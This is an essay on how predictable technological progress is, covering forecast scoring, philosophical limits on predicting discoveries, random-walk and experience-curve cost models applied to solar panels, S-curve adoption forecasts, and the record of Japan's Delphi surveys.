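# How predictable technological progress is in different fields, and what that means for research priorities

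## What does it mean for technological progress to be predictable?

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict which machines, materials, medicines and methods people will have, when they will have them, and how well they will work. Armies, companies and research funders do it because they have to commit money years before they see a result. Their record is uneven. The number of transistors on a computer chip grew along a fairly steady curve for half a century. Commercial fusion power, which physicists began to promise in the 1950s, still does not exist. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by chance in 1928, when he noticed a contaminated dish. Anyone deciding how much to spend today on advanced AI, or on medicines against ageing, would like to know which of these histories the field will resemble.

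Forecasting became a discipline after the Second World War, mostly because the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) says the field arguably began with *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 survey for the US Army Air Forces. The 2010 report defines a technology forecast as a prediction of the "invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of something useful. This definition covers several different questions but leaves out the technology's effects on society, which funders care about a great deal.

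### Five things a forecast can be about

A forecast can be about whether a technology will ever exist, when it will arrive, how fast its cost or performance will improve, how widely people will adopt it, or what effect it will have on society. People tend not to distinguish between these when they call a field predictable.

In 1839 the French physicist Edmond Becquerel found that light could drive an electric current, and by the 1880s inventors had built selenium cells that turned roughly 1% of sunlight into electricity. So people could confidently predict early on that some device would make power from the sun. It was much harder to predict whether such a device would ever be worth buying, and harder still to predict when. Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical silicon cell in 1954. It grew out of a chance observation around 1940, when Russell Ohl, an engineer there, noticed that a cracked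 piece of silicon produced a voltage under a lamp. It is hard to say what evidence in 1930 would have pointed to the 1950s rather than the 1990s.

Once factories were making solar panels, their price was easier to predict than their adoption or their effects on society. The price has fallen by about a fifth each time cumulative production doubled, from around $100 per watt in the mid-1970s (in today's money) to well under $1, so extending the trend would have predicted it well. Adoption was harder to predict because it depended heavily on subsidies and Chinese industrial policy, which cost curves don't include. Through much of the 2000s and 2010s, the main scenarios of the International Energy Agency, which many readers took as forecasts, showed far less new solar capacity than countries went on to install. The effects on society were also hard to foresee. It is hard to imagine anyone in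 1975 giving useful odds on midday electricity prices dropping below zero in sunny regions, or on one country making most of the world's panels.

Which things are harder to predict can differ from one technology to another. Chemists can often estimate the cost of making a new drug years before anyone knows whether it works.

### Narrow, and right as often as claimed

Anyone can make a forecast that is certain to come true by making it vague enough. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, gives the example of estimating a tree's height. An observer who guesses 25 feet can be quite sure that the true height is within 5 feet of that, virtually certain that it is within 10, and completely sure that it is between one inch and 100 yards, but the last range is too wide to be useful. Because forecasts become less certain as they become more detailed, a measure of predictability has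 to include both detail and certainty. A field is predictable to the extent that forecasts about it can be narrow and still be right as often as the forecaster claims.

A forecaster is calibrated if she is right as often as she claims to be. Events to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and her 90% ranges for a future price contain the actual price about nine times in ten. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so if she gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, she may not have made a mistake. Narrow ranges do not make a field predictable if the actual values keep falling outside them.

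For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score puts calibration and sharpness into a single number. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. Take the probability *p* that the forecaster gave, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

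A perfect Brier score is 0. A forecaster who is always certain and always wrong gets 1, and one who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose forecasters are asked whether each of five technologies in development will be on sale in ten years. In the past, three in five similar projects reached the market in that time. A vague forecaster therefore gives every project a 60% chance, while a sharp forecaster studies the projects and gives each one either 90% or 10%.

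| Technology | On sale in ten years? | Vague forecast | Squared error | Sharp forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| B | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| C | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.81 |
| D | No | 60% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.01 |
| E | No | 60% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.24 | | 0.17 |

The vague forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since she said 60% and three out of five happened. She still scores worse because her answers don't distinguish between the five projects. The sharp forecaster was badly wrong about C, and his penalty for that miss was about twenty times the total for his other four answers. If he had also given A only 10%, his score would have been 0.33 and the vague forecaster would have won. On questions where the true rate is 60%, a forecaster who always says 90% or 10% beats her constant 60% only if he is wrong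 less than about 29% of the time.

Five questions are too few to show whether a forecaster is calibrated. A forecaster whose 90% statements come true 90% of the time will still get at least one out of five wrong about 41% of the time. Technology forecasts often take ten or twenty years to resolve, so few forecasters have a long enough record to judge.

The vague forecaster also serves as a baseline, a simple rule that a forecast must beat to show skill. The sharp forecaster's error is 29% below hers (1 − 0.17/0.24). A raw score is hard to interpret without a baseline because it depends heavily on the questions. Anyone can score close to 0 when predicting whether the sun will rise, while 0.25 is the best expected score on fair coin tosses. For a technology with a price history, the natural baselines are "the trend continues" and "nothing changes". Forecasters may not agree on any baseline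 for a technology that does not exist yet, which is a large part of why claims about such technologies are hard to check.

To compare projects, funders also need each one's expected value, which is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A project certain to yield benefits worth 100 has an expected value of 100. A project with a 5% chance of yielding 3,000, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 150, though its outcome is far less predictable. If the real chance is 2%, its expected value falls to 60 and the safe project is the better choice. So a wide spread of outcomes does not by itself count against a project, but a miscalibrated probability can easily lead funders to choose the wrong one. Expected value works less well for dates, because a technology that may never arrive has no meaningful average arrival date. Forecasters do better to give the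 probability that it will exist by a given year, such as 2040 or 2060.

The National Research Council holds that a forecast does not strictly have to be accurate to succeed. Nobody can know beforehand whether a particular forecast is accurate, and the Council counts a forecast as successful if it leads to better decisions than its users would have made without it. This is a sensible way to judge usefulness but a poor test of predictability, since a forecast can do good by accident, or by prompting people to prepare for something that never happens.

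### Why a field can look more foreseeable than it is

Measured predictability comes from comparing old forecasts with what happened. Perceived predictability is how predictable people believe a field to be, and it can be higher than measured predictability.

Progress can follow an orderly trend in past data and still be hard to predict. A curve fitted to past data passes close to the points because the points determined it, whereas a forecaster has to draw the curve before the points exist. People also remember the trends that lasted, which are the ones that get names. Processor clock speeds rose for decades alongside the number of transistors, then stalled in the mid-2000s when chips could no longer shed the heat. Few people outside the industry think of that when they cite Moore's law as proof that computing is predictable. A chart of a trend doesn't show the forces behind it, and the National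 Research Council warns that extrapolation depends on those forces and becomes much harder when they change.

Accurate predictions are also more memorable than wrong ones. *Suspense and surprise in the book of technology* (2024), a study of how foreseeable innovations are, cites the 1989 film *Back to the Future Part II* as an example of accurate prediction because it showed virtual meetings in 2015. The film also showed flying cars and hoverboards in 2015, so its record would look much worse if all its gadgets were counted.

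The National Research Council describes the "genius forecast", in which one expert predicts from intuition, as particularly vulnerable to bias. Panels dilute the bias of any one member but introduce dominant personalities and groupthink. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, developed the Delphi survey to avoid these problems. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. The range of answers is supposed to narrow from round to round, but this narrowing doesn't test whether the forecast is calibrated.

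Forecasters can be overconfident in either direction. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), a sceptical paper on the arrival of human-level AI, draws on the writers Arthur C. Clarke and Gwern Branwen to argue that intelligent experts have rashly declared new technologies impossible because they could not imagine a way to build them. The paper adds that forecasters also make the opposite error, failing to imagine obstacles that could delay a technology. In both cases they assume that what they cannot imagine does not exist, and so give too narrow a range of outcomes. Rescher calls a related habit "normality bias": forecasters leave out really new ideas because these look bizarre beforehand.

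A poor forecasting record does not prove that a field is unpredictable, though, because somebody with a better method might forecast it more accurately. Showing that nobody could requires an argument from principle.

### Can anyone predict a discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* that nobody can predict the course of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. Historicism was his word for theories, including Marxism, that claim to find the laws of historical development and foretell the next stage. He concluded that this aim is mistaken because no theory of history can provide a basis for such predictions.

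Popper's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that we cannot predict the growth of knowledge. He defends it briefly in a line quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had fully understood the internet, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper accepted that this was not a logical proof. His later proof, in *The Open Universe* (1982), aims to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

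The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made the same point with a story in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981). A man in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. He describes the rim, the hub and the axle, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel now, because he has just done it. MacIntyre concludes, in a passage quoted in Ballor's *Tempering predictions of progress*, that "the notion of the prediction of radical conceptual innovation is itself conceptually incoherent". *The Hard Problem of Future of Science* applies the argument to physics, saying that anyone predicting in 1901 that someone would formulate general relativity would have needed Einstein's field equations, and so would already have formulated the theory.

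MacIntyre was criticizing social scientists and the managers who borrow their authority, and conceptual innovation was only one of his reasons for doubting them. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, a summary of the chapter, lists the others: people cannot predict some of their own future actions, social life resembles a game in which each side responds to the other, and trivial accidents can change an outcome. These reasons apply much more to adoption and social effects than to invention, and they help to explain why a solar forecaster could be right about price and wrong about installations. In an earlier paper, *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), MacIntyre had concluded that attempts at scientific explanation in those fields are bound to fail. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this conclusion, pointing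 out that it would make social science impossible. That is a serious objection, but it does not by itself refute MacIntyre. By the time of *After Virtue*, he allowed that more modest prediction is possible and that people need it to plan their lives.

The usual reply is that one can forecast the rate of progress without knowing its content. Ballor himself says that radical innovations are statistically quite likely to happen, even if nobody can know what they will be. Rescher, who is otherwise as pessimistic as MacIntyre, sees no inherent problem in predicting that a certain discovery will be made, only in predicting its nature. A physicist in 1901 could not have predicted general relativity, but he knew that Mercury's orbit drifted in a way that Newton's theory did not explain, and could reasonably have bet that somebody would account for it within thirty years. Similarly, someone who forecast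 in 1980 that solar panels would get cheaper did not need to foresee the diamond-coated wires that manufacturers would later use to slice silicon thinly.

I think the reply succeeds against the broad claim that progress is unpredictable, because a trend in cost per watt can hold even if we know nothing about the next decade's inventions.

Probabilistic forecasting is also consistent with the limits Popper set on his own argument. An article in Mises Wire reports the objection that Marx described tendencies, not inevitable outcomes. If that is right, Popper's refutation does not apply to Marx. A probabilistic forecast is the same weaker kind of claim.

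Forecasting a rate of progress requires a unit to measure it in. Cost per watt was a meaningful measure for solar panels in 1975, when people were already selling them, but not in 1900. Rescher contrasts knowledge with gold and oil. Geologists can estimate how much gold and oil is still in the ground because they know the extent of the earth, but nobody can compare what science has found with what it has yet to find. Forecasters of rates have to assume that future research will resemble past research, and this assumption is weakest in fields with no past research to go by.

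How far MacIntyre's argument applies also depends on how new the invention is. Witt (2009), in *Propositions About Novelty*, proposes to treat novelty as a matter of degree, and most technology is much less novel than the wheel was. *Suspense and surprise in the book of technology* uses patent classification codes to separate new connections between technical domains that could have been predicted from those that came as a complete surprise. People can also specify many inventions by what they would do. "A drug that adds ten healthy years to life" is clear enough to bet on, though nobody knows the mechanism and the description doesn't guarantee that such a drug is possible. Forecasters cannot list the inventions nobody has thought to describe. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), these might be most future technologies, and conceptual advances are even harder to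 predict.

Popper's argument still mostly applies to the effects of technology on society, since those depend on what people discover and not just on how fast. Even for these effects, he allowed conditional predictions, which say what will happen if certain conditions hold. An economist in 1975 could not have known that solar panels would become a hundred times cheaper, but could have worked out that, if they did, power companies in sunny countries would buy many of them.

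## How well do past trends predict cost, performance and adoption?

The simplest forecast of a technology's price is that it will follow its past trend. To test how reliable such forecasts are, researchers have to apply the same rule to many products, including unremarkable ones, and measure the errors.

### Moore's law as a random walk

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. The costs of many other products also fall by a roughly constant percentage each year, though usually more slowly. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned this pattern into a model that gives both a forecast and its likely error. If *y*ₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year *t*, then

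*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change in log cost, and *n*ₜ is the random shock in year *t*. The volatility, *K*, is the standard deviation of the shocks. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% in an average year. A volatility of 0.15 means the change in a typical year is about 15 percentage points above or below that average.

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift, in which every shock is permanent. Suppose a silicon shortage makes solar panels 15% more expensive than expected this year. Someone who fits a straight line through past prices would expect the price to drop back to the line next year. In a random walk, the extra 15% stays, and the price falls by the usual 10% from its new level. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts starting from the latest price were more accurate on average than forecasts from the fitted line, especially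 for the next few years.

To make a forecast, take the average yearly change over the last *m* years and add it to the latest log cost once for each year ahead. This can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, and after τ years they contribute a variance of *K*²τ. The drift is also slightly wrong, because the forecaster estimated it from only *m* noisy years. The variance of that estimate is *K*²/*m*, and because the same mistake repeats every year, it contributes *K*²τ²/*m* after τ years. Adding the two gives

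Expected squared error = *K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

If the forecaster also has to estimate the volatility, the error is larger by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3).

With five yearly changes of data, the bracket equals 1.2 one year ahead, 10 five years ahead and 100 twenty years ahead. Error in estimating the drift accounts for 80 of that 100. With 33 yearly changes, the twenty-year figure falls to 32. A longer record therefore improves long forecasts a great deal but hardly affects forecasts for the next year.

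### What the hindcasts showed

Farmer and Lafond gathered yearly costs for 66 products, from transistors and plastics to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each product and every possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, forecast the costs in later years and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

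The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were roughly twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attributed the gap to shocks that carry over, so that an unexpected price rise this year makes another one more likely next year. They found that a carry-over strength of θ = 0.63 matched the errors well at almost every horizon. With that adjustment, the spread of the errors also matched the model's prediction, so they could give calibrated estimates of how wrong their forecasts were likely to be.

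Some of this agreement is built in, since Farmer and Lafond chose θ to match the errors. When they estimated θ directly from the individual series, the average was only about 0.25, which their tests mostly rejected as too small to explain the errors, so something besides carry-over may be inflating them. They also doubt that one value of θ is right for every technology. Beyond about 11 years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast.

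The 6,391 forecasts also amount to fewer independent tests. They overlap, so a single odd year affects many of them, and long records supply far more forecasts than short ones. Going by the lengths of the records, American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 forecasts, about a fifth of the total. Farmer and Lafond found that the overall picture stays the same when they weight every technology equally or drop half of them at random. But only nine of the 53 records are long enough to test a forecast 20 years ahead, and milk supplies 54 of those 121 tests.

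The sample is also lopsided, since 39 of the 53 products are chemicals or metals and none are medicines or software. Many of the chemical records stop around 1972 because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published that year. They therefore miss the 1973 oil shock, which made the raw materials for plastics much more expensive.

Cost is only a rough measure of performance. It works well for transistors and DNA sequencing, where a cheaper unit does the same job. Televisions improved enormously while their price per set fell only modestly, so price per set understates their progress. Farmer and Lafond expect that better units would have made their forecasts more accurate. This is plausible, but nobody can check it without the data.

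### Solar panels from 2013 to 2030

Farmer and Lafond used their method to forecast the price of solar panels, which cost about $0.82 per watt in 2013. The 33 yearly changes in their data gave the log price a drift of −0.10 per year and a volatility of 0.15. At that drift, the log price should fall by 1.7 over the 17 years to 2030. The median forecast is therefore e^−1.7, or about 18%, of the 2013 price, which is about $0.15 per watt in 2013 money.

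To find the spread, they replaced the bracket in the error formula with *A*\*/(1 + θ²), where

*A*\* = −2θ + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)θ/*m* + θ²) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

With θ = 0.63, *m* = 33 and τ = 17, *A*\* is about 66 and *A*\*/(1 + θ²) is about 47, compared with 26 if shocks did not carry over. Multiplying 47 by the squared volatility (0.0225) gives a variance of about 1.07, or a standard deviation of about 1.03. For the price not to fall at all, the log price would have to end up at least 1.7 (about 1.65 standard deviations) above the median forecast, which has about a 5% chance of happening. The 95% range for 2030 is very wide, from about $0.02 to $1.13.

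Solar panel prices have so far fallen faster than the formula's median forecast. pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026) put the export price of standard Chinese panels at $0.106 per watt in mid-November 2026 (TOPCon is a common type of silicon cell). US consumer prices have risen by roughly 40% since 2013, so that is about $0.075 in 2013 dollars. For 2026, the formula gives a median of $0.22 and about a one in ten chance of a price as low as $0.075.

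American buyers paid much more, an average of $0.344 per watt for panels delivered with duties paid in the first quarter of 2026 (S&P Global, 2026). That is about $0.24 in 2013 money, close to the median forecast. Neither price is quite the same as the one in the 2013 series, so the comparison is rough. Both fall well inside the 95% range for 2026 ($0.04 to $1.21), though results for one technology can't show whether a forecasting method is calibrated.

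Trade policy can also produce shocks. The Chinese export price of solar panels was $0.088 in November 2025, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar cell prices extend four-week slide as rebate concerns ease* (2025). By January it had risen to $0.115, which pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026) linked to the end of a Chinese export tax rebate and to more expensive cells. Even after easing, the price in November 2026 was about 20% higher than a year earlier, though the benchmark covered slightly different panels. The trend implied a 10% fall, so the price was nearly two volatilities above it, even though the panels had not got worse.

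Prices can also exaggerate progress. *Inventory Replenishment and High Production Pressure Cause Module Prices to Loosen Again* (Shanghai Metals Market, October 2026) reported that Chinese panels were selling for little more than most makers' cash costs. Some of the fall in prices since 2013 is therefore probably due to too many factories competing for too few orders, and that part could reverse if enough factories closed.

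### Faster progress is also more erratic

Farmer and Lafond found that the technologies whose costs fell fastest also had the most volatile costs. Across the 53 products, volatility was roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, and this line explained 87% of the variation in volatility. A few very fast-improving technologies influence this fit disproportionately. A fit on a logarithmic scale, which reduces their influence, explained 73%.

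The table shows four of the technologies. The last two columns apply the formula from the solar example to a forecast ten years ahead.

| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Median cost after ten years, as a share of the start | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | 0.02 | 82% | 69% to 98% |
| Solar panels | −0.10 | 0.15 | 37% | 9% to 150% |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 0.7% | 0.07% to 6% |
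| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 0.02% | almost nothing to more than 100% |

Milk has the narrowest forecast range of the four, so it is the most predictable by that measure, and transistors, Moore's own example, are much less so. The forecast for transistors could be nearly ten times too high or too low. But a forecaster could still be almost certain that transistors would become far cheaper, which is enough for many decisions. The trend would be reliable enough for a company planning a product that needs transistors at a twentieth of today's cost, but not for one that had to budget for them to the nearest 10%.

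DNA sequencing has only 13 years of data, and its forecast range is so wide that it is almost useless. Progress was also less even than the average suggests. The cost of reading a human genome fell about twentyfold in one year around 2008, when laboratories switched to a new kind of machine, and the model treats that drop as an unusually large shock. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect fast progress to be erratic, but they suggested that investors may be accepting more risk for higher returns, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

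### Counting production instead of years

Moore's law relates progress only to time. In 1936, the American engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aircraft depended on how many had already been built, and fell by a fixed percentage each time that total doubled. This relationship, called the experience curve, implies that people can make a technology cheaper sooner by making more of it, which matters for decisions about subsidies.

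Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six rules of this kind using hindcasts on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. One rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. Differences in error between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between rules, and products such as beer, sodium and aluminium were the easiest to forecast.

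The two laws perform alike because production usually grows at a steady rate, as the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose solar panels get 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, and production grows by 36% a year. Production then doubles about every 2.25 years, so the price falls by about 10% a year. Someone looking only at the price record could not tell whether time or production was responsible.

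*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows that Wright's law and Moore's law have identical expected errors if production grows at a perfectly constant rate. Wright's law gains an advantage when production rises and falls a lot, because the swings make it easier to estimate how strongly cost responds to production. In the paper's data on 51 products, the swings were mostly small, and the two laws again tended to do about equally well. The question is not fully settled, since Stephan Alberth found experience curves far superior in a 2008 study.

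These comparisons slightly favour Wright's law because the hindcasts assume that future production is known. In practice, a forecaster has to predict production too, which adds error. Lafond and colleagues therefore consider Moore's law more convenient when little is expected to change, and Wright's law more useful for predicting the effects of a policy. But Wright's law predicts those effects correctly only if higher production causes lower costs. Some of the correlation could instead arise because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

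Nagy and colleagues also forecast that electricity from rooftop panels would cost about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Electricity costs are harder to forecast than panel prices because they also depend on installation, interest and sunshine. Installation costs have fallen much more slowly than panel prices. Farmer and Lafond note an accepted bid of 6 cents for a solar plant in Dubai as early as 2014, but low costs are far easier to achieve at a desert power station than on a roof.

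### Experts and energy scenarios

Funders more often ask experts for forecasts than extrapolate past trends. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both approaches on six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They took cost forecasts that experts had made in earlier years, calculated what Moore's and Wright's laws would have predicted at the time, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. The ranges from the two laws contained the actual cost much more often, and their medians were closer to it. In forecasts for 2030, experts' ranges tended to be narrower than those from the two laws, which suggests overconfidence.

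Both approaches underestimated progress for almost all six technologies, though. The sample is small, and the errors may have had a common cause, since governments were heavily subsidising several of the technologies at the time.

The large computer models that climate researchers use to build scenarios underestimated how fast solar costs would fall. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections from these models for 2010 to 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Simply extending the earlier trend of 10% a year would have been much closer.

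Past trends predicted adoption less well. Farmer and Lafond compared an International Energy Agency scenario, in which solar panels supply 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, with a simple extension of solar's growth, in which solar supplies 20% of all energy by 2027. They gave no error range for the extension and warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from a steady trend. According to Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, solar produced 1.9 trillion of the 31 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity the world generated in 2024. That is about 6% of electricity and a much smaller share of energy, so the extended trend will almost certainly miss by a wide margin. The agency's scenario looks too low, since solar already has more than a third of the share the scenario gives it in 2050.

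### How far adoption will go

Adoption cannot grow exponentially forever, because eventually most people who want a technology have it. It usually follows an S-curve, so a forecaster has to guess where it will level off, which is very hard early on. Wagenvoort tested the standard ways of fitting S-curves in simulations and found that they tend to put the ceiling too low, even when adoption really follows an S-curve. This sometimes happens even when the first 30% of the curve is known.

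Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, an August 2026 working paper, tried to solve this by learning the shape from technologies that had finished growing. They collected the histories of 120, from canals to mobile phones, and fitted the same type of curve to each. In that curve the growth rate at any moment is

*r* = *k* × (1 − (*Y*/*L*)^β)

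where *Y* is the current level of adoption, *L* is its ceiling, *k* is the growth rate at the start and β sets the shape. The familiar logistic curve has β = 1, so growth slows to half its initial rate when adoption reaches half its ceiling. The best single value across the 120 technologies was about 2/3. At half the ceiling, growth has then already slowed to 37% of its initial rate, and the second half takes longer than the first. In the version of the study in Wagenvoort's thesis, this curve explained 93% of the variation once each technology had its own start date, speed and ceiling.

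The hindcasts started from the time when each technology had reached 5% of its eventual level, and 68 technologies had enough data by then. The median error was within a factor of two, in some cases up to 100 years later, though up to half of the forecasts could have missed by more. A technology at 5% has yet to grow twentyfold, so a forecast that is off by a factor of two is still useful.

However, nobody knows at the time that a technology is at 5% of its ceiling. According to the thesis, solar power could now be anywhere between 0.3% and 14% of its ceiling, because its growth still looks almost exponential. Wind's growth has begun to slow, and its range is proportionally much narrower, at 12% to 63%. The working paper's median forecast for solar in 2050 is about 85 petawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as all the useful energy people consume today. The 90% range is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours,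 compared with 4 to 17 for wind.

Earlier in 2026 the thesis had given 13 to 470 for solar, so the upper end depends a lot on how the forecaster builds the model. At that end, solar would supply more than three times the useful energy people consume now. People would have to find enormous new uses for it, and the curve contains no information about demand, storage or power grids. The low end is more informative because even it is above 7.7 petawatt-hours in 2050, the middle of the 1,837 scenarios that the thesis took from the latest assessment by the UN's climate panel.

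*Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that wind and solar grow fast at first in each country and then settle into slower, steady growth, with bursts and slowdowns along the way. Measures designed for these phases performed better than fitted S-curves in its hindcasts. These findings are compatible with the working paper's forecast of the world total, because bursts in different countries partly cancel out, but they suggest that a government should not predict its own country's growth from the global curve. In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, Tankwa (2026) argues that S-curves describe regularities in the data but do not explain why adoption grows, and warns that people are especially likely to fit them overconfidently to young technologies.

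### Technologies without a useful trend

All of these hindcasts leave out most of the technologies that disappointed. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 series because the costs had not clearly fallen, including those for petrol, crude oil, sugar and nuclear electricity, which doubled or tripled in cost in the US. Dropping them is reasonable in a study of improving technologies, but it relies on hindsight, because an investor in 1960 could not have known that solar costs would fall and nuclear costs would not.

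The random walk would probably still have beaten the experts on nuclear power, because after a few years of rising costs it would have projected further rises. Expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Forecasting was hardest at the start, when governments were making the largest commitments and there were no past costs to extrapolate from. Even late in a technology's history, a forecast for a single plant can be badly wrong. Hinkley Point C, a British nuclear station, was due to open in 2023 when Farmer and Lafond wrote, but it was still under construction in 2026.

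The selection is stricter for adoption. Wagenvoort and colleagues started with 1,362 series and kept 120, all of which had passed 80% of their ceiling. Many of the others were duplicates, too short or of poor quality, so exclusion doesn't mean that a technology failed. But a technology that stalled early would hardly ever have qualified. Only fourteen Concordes ever entered airline service, and an airline in 1970 could not have predicted that from curves fitted to mobile phones and canals. The factor of two applies to technologies that go on to spread widely, and is little help in estimating the chance that a new one will.

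Before a technology exists, there is no trend to extrapolate. The error formula needs at least four yearly changes, and therefore five years of prices. Solar panels cost $256 per watt in 1956, but the record behind the 2013 forecast begins in 1980. Fusion power has no price per kilowatt-hour yet. AI models have performance records, but most go back less than a decade. A drug that slows ageing has neither a price nor an agreed measure of progress.

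## How accurate have expert forecasts of inventions been, field by field?

When funders have no past trend to extrapolate, they usually ask experts. The longest record of how such forecasts turn out comes from Japan, where the government has asked researchers about every five years since 1971 to predict when particular technologies will arrive over the next 30 years. Specialists have later checked these predictions against what happened.

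### How a Delphi survey runs

The Japanese surveys use RAND's Delphi method. Panels of specialists first write a list of topics. Each topic describes a development and the stage it should reach, such as scientists explaining something, engineers developing it, or the public using it widely. For the latest survey, eight panels chose about 836 topics looking ahead to 2055, according to the 2024 invitation to respondents from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP).

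In the first round, respondents say how important each topic is, when they expect it to happen and what stands in the way. The organisers work out the median year and the range that covers the middle half of the answers. In the second round, the same people see these results and answer the questions again. Some respondents move towards the majority, and the new median becomes the forecast. In RAND's classic version, people with extreme answers also explain them in writing, so that the others can consider their reasons.

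The second round of a survey usually changes the median forecast little. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, compared the two rounds of Japan's tenth survey. The median moved for about a fifth of the topics, typically to a date two or three years later. For about half of the topics, the range of answers narrowed to around five years. This is little evidence that experts can predict something decades away that precisely, because between the rounds they had learned only what their colleagues thought.

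Asking many people may still make forecasts more accurate. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, argued that Delphi surveys have an advantage over small panels of specialists, who tend to be too optimistic about their own subjects. The surveys covered in *A critical evaluation of 42, large‐scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (Belton, Cuhls and Wright, 2022) had about 2,000 participants on average.

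### What became of Japan's forecasts

Around the end of 2009, twelve panels graded each topic from the first five surveys as fully, partly or not realised (Yokoo 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). They judged that about 70% had been at least partly realised.

The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* gives the grades for each survey about 20 years after it took place.

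| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of topics that had fully come true fell by almost two thirds, but the topics also changed, so the fall doesn't show that the experts got worse. From 1982 onwards, the surveys contained more topics about scientific understanding and widespread use. The Institute points out that widespread use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so graders often choose "partly". Experts had also expected about 24% of the 1971 topics in the near term, compared with under 2% of the 1992 topics, so fewer of the later topics should have come true after 20 years.

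The newest assessment covers the surveys of the 1990s and used a more careful procedure, described in the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022). Graders first looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports, then asked NISTEP's network of experts about the unclear cases, and then took the results to specialists in each field. They judged that about 70% of 1,596 topics had come true at least partly. NISTEP published the full assessment as Kuroki and Yokoo (2023), *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*.

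The two 70% figures are not quite comparable, because the newer list includes 147 topics from 1992 that graders had already marked as failures. Depending on how many of those have since come true, the rate for the other 1,449 topics could be from about 67% to 77%.

The figure also depends heavily on what counts as "partly". In the 2022 assessment, graders could mark a topic partly realised if some of it had happened, or if its wording was vague but something similar existed. One topic from 1992 was that scientists would explain how individuals age and apply the knowledge to anti-ageing therapy. The experts expected this in 2018. The 2009 panel marked it partly realised already, although no regulator had approved a drug to slow ageing.

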